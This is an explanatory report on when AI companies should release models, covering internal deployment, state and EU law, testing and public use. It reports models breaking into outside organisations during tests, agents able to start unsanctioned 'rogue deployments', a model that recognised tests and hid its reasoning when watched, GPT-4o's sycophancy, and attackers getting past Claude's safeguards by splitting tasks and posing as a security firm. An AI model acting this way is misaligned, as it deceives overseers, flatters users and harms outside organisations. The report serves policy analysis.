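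*Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by Acharya and Delaney at IAPS, recommends security practices like those in nuclear and biological research, and more US government access to information about internal models. In a later report, Delaney and other colleagues ask companies to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The company would describe the means, motive and opportunity for harm, both from misbehaviour by the model and from misuse by insiders. Delaney and colleagues want the information about insiders to go confidentially to regulators, because publishing it could help a malicious employee.

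A company could follow all of these measures and still keep its best model from the public for a year. They would reduce the danger of a corrupted successor but do little about one company having capabilities that no one else has.

### Break-ins during tests in 2026

In 2026, models damaged outside organisations while their developers were testing them. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face. KTVU reports that the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. On 30 July, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, which it declined to name. Meta and Google later disclosed similar break-ins. Meta blamed a testing company's misconfiguration, which had let its model reach the internet.

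These cases confirm METR's warning that a model can harm outsiders without being on sale, but they are weaker evidence for the blog post's argument. Several happened during cybersecurity tests, where models are supposed to attack something, so they partly reflect poor test isolation. No model in these cases tampered with its successor's training.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined that kind of danger more directly. It assessed whether AI agents inside four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but couldn't have made it highly robust against efforts to stop it. METR expected this to change substantially within months. On METR's assessment, the internal models of early 2026 were not yet capable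 of a takeover, but the author's concern about future models was reasonable.

The break-ins don't show whether delaying release does harm, because companies would have tested these models whatever their release dates. A longer testing period creates more opportunities for such accidents, but it also gives engineers more time to find faults before customers do. Measuring the net effect would require comparing similar models released after different delays, and nobody appears to have done this.

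The cases mainly show how late outsiders learn of problems. Google's model broke into three companies in May, but Google didn't disclose this until 18 September, at least 110 days later, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. Releasing the model earlier probably wouldn't have exposed the attacks, but a duty to report them could have.

### Laws that apply at release

If a law imposes requirements on release but not on internal use, a company can avoid or postpone them by keeping its model internal. The blog post raises the concern that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act could widen the gap between internal and released models. All three laws have duties that begin at release, but they also cover internal use to different degrees.

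| Law or bill | At release | During internal use |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a report on the model | Manage catastrophic risk and send the state confidential summaries |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, plus registration of large developers |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Give regulators a detailed report on the model | Coverage disputed; the code asks for a general safety framework and reports of serious incidents |
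| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill from 2025 | No release without compliance | Hand over code and weights on request, with no ban on internal use |

The California law probably delays releases less than the post implies. According to the copy of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, a company can publish the report on the day of release, whereas the post describes it as due before then. The company must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to use any, although the post describes them as required. A system card, the document that companies already publish with a new model, meets the requirement if it contains the right information. New York also lets a company publish its report when it releases the model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

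SB 53 also applies to internal use. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from models it uses itself, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, though the law doesn't define the word. It must send summaries of its internal risk assessments to a state office every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, so a model can enter internal use and be announced between two summaries. The framework required by the RAISE Act must also cover internal use, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

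These summaries inform officials but do little to inform the public. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) examined the California bill in August and lists a section on publishing assessments of internal use. The version enacted in September made the summaries confidential and exempted them from public records requests. The state also has no independent means of checking them, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps*.

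SB 53's incident rules would probably have missed most of the 2026 break-ins. A company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, such as more than $1 billion in damage. Without such harm, an incident counts only if a model deceived its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when the company never releases the model, so it might have applied to more of the break-ins at companies that signed it.

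*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* describes whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment as an open question. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", but for general-purpose models it refers only to placing them on the market. One of the Act's recitals suggests that a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which would cover most internal models. Even so, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that regulators get detailed test results only when a company markets a model. A company that keeps a model internal can avoid handing over its most informative report, so the author's worry applies more strongly in Europe than in California.

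The federal bill would create the clearest incentive to keep a model in-house. It defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on releasing models that don't comply would not apply to a model that only staff use. Officials could demand the model's code and weights, but only if they knew it existed.

Legislators could avoid this by basing duties on what a model does. A model that does important research or can change a company's infrastructure would then need the same safeguards whether or not customers had it. Regulators would still depend on companies to report such uses honestly. A limit on the computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but it might not reflect the danger. If a regulator penalized a company by blocking its releases until its internal use complied, the gap between its internal and released models would grow for as long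 as the penalty lasted.

The author also worries that making companies liable for harm would delay release without affecting internal use, because internal use does no direct harm. The break-ins weaken that argument, since a test inside OpenAI could cause Hugging Face a loss. A well-written liability law would therefore give companies a reason to be careful before release too.

### Limited release as an alternative

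A company could give outside researchers and officials early access to a model without releasing it to everyone. The author guesses that this would miss most of the benefits of general release, because general release reveals more about a model's true capabilities and makes more people aware of them. The amount lost varies by benefit.

Limited access can work better than general release for finding a misaligned internal model. For its 2026 report, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working through a problem). The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. A paying customer would learn little of this. SB 53 makes such access easier to grant because letting an outsider use a model mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, which would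 require a public report.

METR described several weaknesses in the arrangement. Any company could leave without the public finding out. Companies could remove confidential information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. But these problems came from the voluntary terms, and selling the models to the public wouldn't have solved them. A law could require companies to admit evaluators and let the evaluators publish what they found.

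A limited release raises public awareness less than a full release does, although an announcement can make up for some of the difference, as it did for Mythos Preview. For example, METR notes that people who know realistic image generators exist can be suspicious of fake photographs without having made one. An announcement is less useful to a school or hospital that needs to learn how a model would change its daily work.

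Giving only selected partners access before release does little to spread power, because the company can choose partners that won't compete with it or criticise it. Adding independent universities, public bodies and smaller firms would help, but each addition makes it more likely that someone will misuse the model or copy it for a rival.

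## The case that timing is the wrong decision to focus on

Some critics think the debate over early and late release focuses on the wrong decision. A company could choose its date well and still release a model that fails basic tests, speed up a dangerous race, change little in most workplaces or avoid accountability for the damage. The critics disagree about whether to focus instead on what happens before release or long after it.

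### Conditions instead of dates

Karnofsky (2024) notes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that US drug approval generally requires studies of a drug's effects on predefined indicators of health. The launch date therefore depends on the results. Amodei's proposed law would treat AI models similarly. Under such a rule, a company could release a model as soon as it passed the required tests, but not before, whether that took three weeks or more than a year. Arguing over whether a delay should last two months or six would then be a distraction.

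Nobody yet has tests for AI as settled as those for drugs. Karnofsky points out that risk assessments for nuclear plants cover a limited set of dangers, those that could damage the reactor core. For AI, biological weapons alone raise many questions. A company would need to know which steps of making a weapon its model makes easier, for which weapons and kinds of users, and whether its safeguards would still work if someone stole the model. Karnofsky thinks mature answers could easily take decades. He recommends that companies adopt rough conditions now and revise them often, as they do with their products. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a financial interest in how strictly people judge such conditions.

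Even a precise release condition doesn't specify how long to test. Suppose a company will release a model only if it does something seriously harmful in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. To be 95% confident of this, testers need about 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure, because a model that fails once in 10,000 tasks would complete that many without failing only about 5% of the time. At 1,000 tasks a day, the test takes a month. If the company tightens the limit to 1 in 100,000, the test takes ten months. The choice of limit therefore largely determines the release date. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

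OpenAI's Astra shows what can happen when that assumption fails. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that the model could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe. The company then had to decide whether to keep investigating, and it released the model anyway.

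In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, calls well-run risk-based regulation the ideal, partly because it would reward a company for choosing a safer algorithm even if the algorithm were ten times less efficient. But risk assessment is subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could abuse it. The group prefers instead to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. It still wants governments to be able to block a model, because it trusts companies even less than governments to weigh the public's interests against their own.

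Conditions are better than dates at stopping a company from releasing a model just because its deadline has arrived. But dates are still needed while the tests are this incomplete. A workable rule would probably need both a list of tests and a minimum period for outsiders to look for problems the list omits.

### The pace of development

For people who worry mainly about AI escaping human control, a release date matters far less than how soon anyone builds a dangerous model. Lifland (2026) made this case for the AI Futures Project on 1 December, the day after Amodei's second essay, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

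Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown within the US would probably be enough, though Amodei doesn't say so outright. Lifland's group doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, so it thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, the group concludes that the slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

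Part of this disagreement may be about how much safety is enough. In September, Amodei claimed only that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk. Cutting a 20% chance of catastrophe to 5% would greatly reduce the risk, but few people would call 5% very small. Both men could be right about what two years would achieve and still disagree about whether to go ahead afterwards.

The group also modelled the delays that Amodei proposed or announced. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day version, applied throughout, would postpone these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities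 by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

These are medians from one group's model, and Lifland says that the uncertainty is high and that the last figure is probably a little too low. But the general point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If six weeks without pretraining gains only a few days, a hold on general release, which stops no research, can't be expected to gain much more by itself.

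Lifland's group would have the US pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's leaders were determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. In July the group had published a plan for the two countries to pause frontier research together for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared that plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed, but it was otherwise sympathetic.

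Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. When Amodei and other executives called for a slowdown in September, Trump refused because he wanted to keep the US lead, and Beijing called the appeals "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* warns that a slowdown could hold up cures for diseases, and treats building the ability to slow down as separate from using it.

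The best reply to Lifland's group is that release dates affect the pace of development too, because rivals learn from what a company releases. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. They distil American models, for example, and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If US companies held each model back for an extra six months, their rivals would learn from material that was about six months older. ChinaTalk says this "isn't pacing", because American companies would keep building, but that it would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it.

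Releasing models later could support a slowdown but couldn't replace one. A longer lead would give the US more time to slow down before China caught up, which Lifland's group says the US lacks. But even if the delay stopped all copying, the lead would be little more than a year, and the group wants many years. Delays can't stop all copying, because spies can still steal secrets and researchers can still read one another's blogs. Delays would also widen the gap between companies' internal models and the public ones, with the dangers that AI Futures Notes describes.

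### Release and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also think people worry too much about the pace of development. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they argue that a technology changes society only when people build useful products with it and organisations reorganise their work around those products. They expect this to take decades, however quickly the models improve.

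Their main example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electrification did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little by adding electric power to their existing plants. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and managed workers.

AI products can disappoint for similar reasons. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information a hospital doesn't have when it needs the warning. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt new tools slowly, whenever developers release them.

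People can also have access to a model for months without using it. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" model, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model for them. For most people, the change in the product mattered more than the date the capability became available.

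By 2026, AI adoption was broader than before but still limited. Between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on the same survey, found that firms using AI employed 32% of workers. This share is higher than the share of businesses because large firms adopt AI more often. At least half of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used it. But 57% of all adopters used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales.

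These figures don't show how fast adoption is growing. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), the Census Bureau stopped asking in November 2025 whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions", so some of the apparent rise since early 2025 comes from the broader question. Working hours may be a better guide. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that generative AI accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of US work hours in August 2024, and The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) gives 5.7% for a year later. If the two estimates are comparable, the share grew quickly from a low level, rising by at least 60% in a year.

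The National concludes that a slowdown would benefit most businesses because they are far from fully using the models they already have. A hospital, for example, might need two years to connect a model to its records, train its staff and change its procedures. If it can start with today's model, it loses almost nothing from a three-month delay to the next one. A delay matters much more to a user who is waiting for a particular ability and can apply it at once, such as a mathematician stuck on a proof or an attacker looking for a flaw in a bank's software.

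Cyberattacks are the hardest case for the view that adoption limits the speed of change. An attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator, and the victims don't have to adopt AI to be harmed, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Criminals face some practical limits, such as having to turn stolen data into money, but one person with access to a strong model can start causing damage within days of its release.

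Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main defences against misuse lie outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters, secure browsers and trained staff do more good than refusals. To prevent cyberattacks, they want stronger programmes for finding vulnerabilities, with AI helping defenders search their own systems. They argue that restricting models could backfire because determined attackers would train their own tools while defenders would have none.

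This is a good argument against relying on refusals, but it fits badly with the rest of their case. Most defenders are organisations, and if hospitals and banks take years to adopt useful technology, many will also be slow to adopt better defences, while attackers can use a new model immediately. Slow adoption therefore makes the release date matter more for cyberattacks, and gives a company a reason to give defenders access first.

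AI research is another exception, because a developer can use a new model in its own laboratory without persuading any outside organisation to change. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a model couldn't remove bottlenecks in the outside world, such as the time drug trials take, by improving its own design. In a footnote, they accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, but they wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to this. Amodei's account of AI speeding up its own development in 2026 makes the exception matter more, though it doesn't prove them wrong. Narayanan has kept to his view, telling Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026) that the large effects, good and bad, will take decades.

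### What companies build and who answers for it

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter had cited. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a paper on the dangers of language models, complained that the letter's priorities suited its supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

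DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by another co-author, Timnit Gebru, published a longer reply three days after the letter. DAIR objected to treating AI development as a fixed path on which "our only choice is how fast to run". Companies choose what to build, and DAIR thought they were choosing badly, by taking artists' work without permission, exploiting workers and gathering power into a few hands. It wanted laws that would require companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them responsible for what their products generate. It also wanted to give a say to the people most affected, including migrants facing automated border controls and the workers who filter disturbing material out of models' outputs.

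The release date makes no difference to some of these harms. Filtering a model's outputs may give a worker post-traumatic stress before the model goes on sale, and a six-month delay would not help an artist whose pictures are already in the training data. People who argue only about timing can easily miss such harms.

DAIR was less convincing when it dismissed the dangers of more capable models as hypothetical. Since then, AI agents have broken into several companies. Legislators could also use a delay to write the accountability rules that DAIR wants, so its criticism is strongest against a pause in which nobody writes them.

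Ten days after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos, Schneier and Lie (2026) argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that decisions about a technology able to find thousands of exploitable flaws shouldn't depend "solely" on its makers' judgement, "however well intentioned". On this view, Anthropic had no right to make the decision alone, even if withholding Mythos was the correct choice.

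A public body with authority over release would be more accountable than a company. It would still have to choose a date, though, and companies have to act before such a body exists. Companies can also treat legal duties as paperwork. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy "for real". He and Amodei agree that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with AI laws. Liability would give companies a reason to care about harm to outsiders without requiring anyone to agree on the right release date in advance.

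United Nations University's *The Great AI Release* makes another version of this criticism, arguing that generative AI should have gone first to science, where peer review and repeated experiments catch errors. Its main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Instead, the public got chatbots before schools had learned to teach with them and before anyone had built reliable ways to detect fake images or retrain displaced workers.

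AlphaFold is an awkward example because DeepMind built it for one scientific task, and it can't be used to write phishing emails. A general model can use much the same abilities to help a chemist or a fraudster, so putting science first would mean deciding who may use the model and how long everyone else must wait. The essay accepts that keeping AI within institutions was never feasible. Other developers had published open models, competitors would have taken the market, and disabled people and small businesses would have lost useful tools. The essay says public access should have come in phases, starting with lower-risk uses, while governments prepared schools and wrote rules. So although it began by asking what AI should be for, it ends up proposing a timetable for release.

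### What one company can decide today

A company can decide at short notice to delay a model's release. It has this much control over few other important choices, apart from which safeguards it builds and who gets early access. It can't sign a treaty with China, make hospitals reorganise faster or pass a liability law. It can also slow its own development, as OpenAI did in 2026, but then it gives up using better models itself as well as selling them.

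A substitute may appear within months, and a company can withdraw a hosted model, so the release date often matters less than it seems to. Open weights are the exception. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in March, and researchers find in June that the model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A new law could require safeguards on every later model, and a court could hold the developer liable, but neither could retrieve the copies. If the developer had waited until June, it could have acted on the finding before releasing the weights.

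## Whether public use reveals failures that testing misses

In the example of the dangerous virus, waiting until June helps only if researchers can find the flaw while the model is still private. If the flaw would show up only in public use, the developer would know no more in June than it did in March. People who favour early release and people who favour waiting disagree about which kind of flaw is more common.

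For each failure, the answer depends on whether a test or small trial could reveal it, how many people it would hurt before the company noticed it in public use, and whether the company could then repair the harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and later changed the model's personality in a series of updates. An April 2025 update made it sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or excessive agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

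OpenAI had trained the update partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, including one to the model's memory, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

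The company checked the update in four ways before launch.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests | No objection, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |

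OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could stop a launch, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. When good test results conflicted with a few testers' unease, the company went with the results. The programmer Willison (2025) considered this the biggest mistake.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, users' feedback and OpenAI's monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for about five days. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

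OpenAI then changed its release process. It said that faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch even if the measurements looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an "alpha" phase in which users could choose to try some models early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

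This is weaker evidence for iterative deployment than it first appears. OpenAI's tests missed a fault that public use exposed within days, but ordinary users had already tried the new version in the A/B test. OpenAI mostly measured whether they liked it, and people often like flattery. General release added far more users, who could complain in their own words. A few thousand volunteers might have given OpenAI the same warning if it had asked them what was wrong with the answers.

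### How many users it takes to find a rare failure

General release has a clearer advantage when a failure is too rare to appear in a small trial. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming each user in a given week.

| Users with access | Expected victims in a week | Chance of at least one victim |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 5 million | 5 | 99% |
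| 500 million | 500 | Almost 100% |

A trial with 10,000 users would almost certainly miss this failure. A limited release to 5 million would very probably produce a case, with about a hundredth of the harm of a full release. Widening access in steps therefore gives the company most of the information with a fraction of the harm, provided it waits long enough at each step to see the results.

But the table counts harm whether or not the company notices it. A user who enjoys the model's attention may never complain about it, and a grieving family may not read the conversations until months later.

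### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Since August 2025, many users and bereaved families have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, mostly over conversations with GPT-4o. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped twelve of these cases in February and paused them until a judge could take charge. The plaintiffs who requested the grouping argued that OpenAI designed ChatGPT with features that foster psychological dependency, such as a memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms and "heightened sycophancy". According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they use familiar legal claims, including negligence and strict liability for a defective product.

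No court appears to have decided whether these allegations are true. In August, the coordinated cases had got only as far as the choice of the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A separate suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. In April, a federal judge ruled only that it could proceed alongside a similar suit in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

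*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the states sued on 14 October under their consumer protection laws. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already has safeguards for children. *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and restrict OpenAI's work on self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

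OpenAI also denies responsibility for the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents brought one of the first suits. PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny* reports the company's claims that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company attributing the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product.

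The suits concern events well outside the five days in April 2025. Raine died two weeks before the update. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in its consumer app until 13 February 2026, more than nine months after it withdrew the update, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If the plaintiffs are right, public use quickly exposed the version that flattered everyone, but OpenAI took far longer to deal with a less obvious and more damaging form of the same fault.

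IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* describes a complaint alleging that Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times over 18 months, and that OpenAI had these messages on its servers but never alerted anyone. OpenAI admitted in May 2025 that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

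Individual cases can't show how much harm the model caused overall, because among hundreds of millions of users, some would have died by suicide whatever a chatbot told them. Researchers could learn more by comparing what happened to similar users who had different versions of the model, but most of the data they would need is available only to OpenAI. OpenAI could restore an older model within a day, but that wouldn't undo any deaths the newer one had already caused.

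### Grok's images of real people

Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, failed in a way that was much easier to foresee. Around the start of 2026, people on Musk's social network X used it to undress real people in photographs and shared the results. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that some of the images sexualised children.

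Developers could have known before the public release that people would try this. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, and Stable Diffusion had shown that an image generator could produce child abuse material. The Verge had already reported in August 2025 that Grok's video tool made topless clips of Taylor Swift when the reporter hadn't asked for nudity. A tester could have checked the new feature in minutes by uploading a photograph of a clothed colleague and typing the request.

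X responded at the start of January by warning that users who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok that month, and the European Commission and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened investigations. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said those people hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

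Regulators acted much more slowly than the images spread. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. By 14 October, nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but was still deciding whether X had broken the law. If it thinks X did, it must give X a provisional view and a chance to respond before reaching a final decision. CNA reports that Musk's company had meanwhile stopped British users of the separate Grok app from generating or viewing pornography.

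Ofcom's investigation did reveal a different fault. In some circumstances, users who hadn't proved they were adults could still see pornography on X, and X changed its service. Ofcom is an outside inspector with legal powers to demand information, and its finding suggests that companies and regulators can discover some failures by examining a product more closely instead of releasing it to more people.

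xAI could restrict the image feature, but it could not recall images that others had copied. For a failure that is this easy to predict and this hard to undo, the case for testing before release is very strong.

### Misuse found in live accounts

Criminal use also gives developers information that testers can't easily produce. A company that hosts its model can study suspicious accounts, and since 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic have published reports on what they find.

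In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it described a larger operation by a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. To get past Claude's safeguards, the attackers split the operation into harmless-looking tasks and told the model it was working for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days tracing it, banning accounts and notifying victims.

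Testers could have thought of both tricks, but live accounts showed that real attackers used them together and that they worked. Live accounts can also show that a fear was exaggerated. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that the people behind them mostly used AI to speed up old methods instead of gaining new abilities.

Some misuse begins almost as soon as a model is released. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said one of them turned to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch.

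These reports are useful but incomplete, because a company can describe only the misuse it detects and may not publish all of it. The number of cases it reports could rise because attackers became more active or because its detection improved. The knowledge also came too late to protect the 17 organisations. Developers could learn some of the same things with less risk by first releasing a model to customers whose identity they had checked, but those customers would be less likely to include criminals.

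### A trial slower than the release schedule

Public use is a poor way to find out whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, because the first clear evidence could be an outbreak. Researchers can study part of this question in a laboratory, but doing so takes time.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). The participants worked through laboratory tasks that together represent much of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions and no human guidance. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could do if those safeguards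 failed.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with AI did get further on average, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

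The result is mildly reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Far fewer of the internet group finished the core sequence than the 18.8% the researchers had expected. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. A standard calculation suggests that an 80% chance would have required more than 600 participants, about four times as many as the trial had. The researchers also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since other users may have better tools or be better at getting help from a model.

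The sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared 180 days later, on 18 February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, so participants could use it for only about the last two weeks. By publication, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The trial tested mid-2025 models, so its result can't show how much the much stronger models of 2026 would help a novice.

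If OpenAI had run the same eight weeks of sessions on GPT-5.6 after its general release, the sessions would have ended at about the time Astra's rollout began. A company could shorten the wait by keeping a laboratory ready and starting with an early version of the model. It could also measure progress through individual steps, which showed differences in this trial that the completion rates did not. Even with these changes, a trial with people in a laboratory would take longer than an automated test.

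### Time spent on testing

Companies seem to have shortened some tests as models became more capable. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

IBTimes UK reports that plaintiffs in several suits against OpenAI similarly allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety tests for GPT-4o into one week. They say it did this to launch the model on 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event. If they prove this, it would be an example of competition leading a company to shorten safety tests so that it could release a model sooner.

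Extra testing time helps only if testers look for the right things. OpenAI could have run its April 2025 tests for another month without finding the sycophancy, because none of them measured it. GPT-4's testers were exploring what the model could do, and they kept finding new things. Extra time is more useful for exploring than for repeating a fixed set of tests.

### Models that recognise tests

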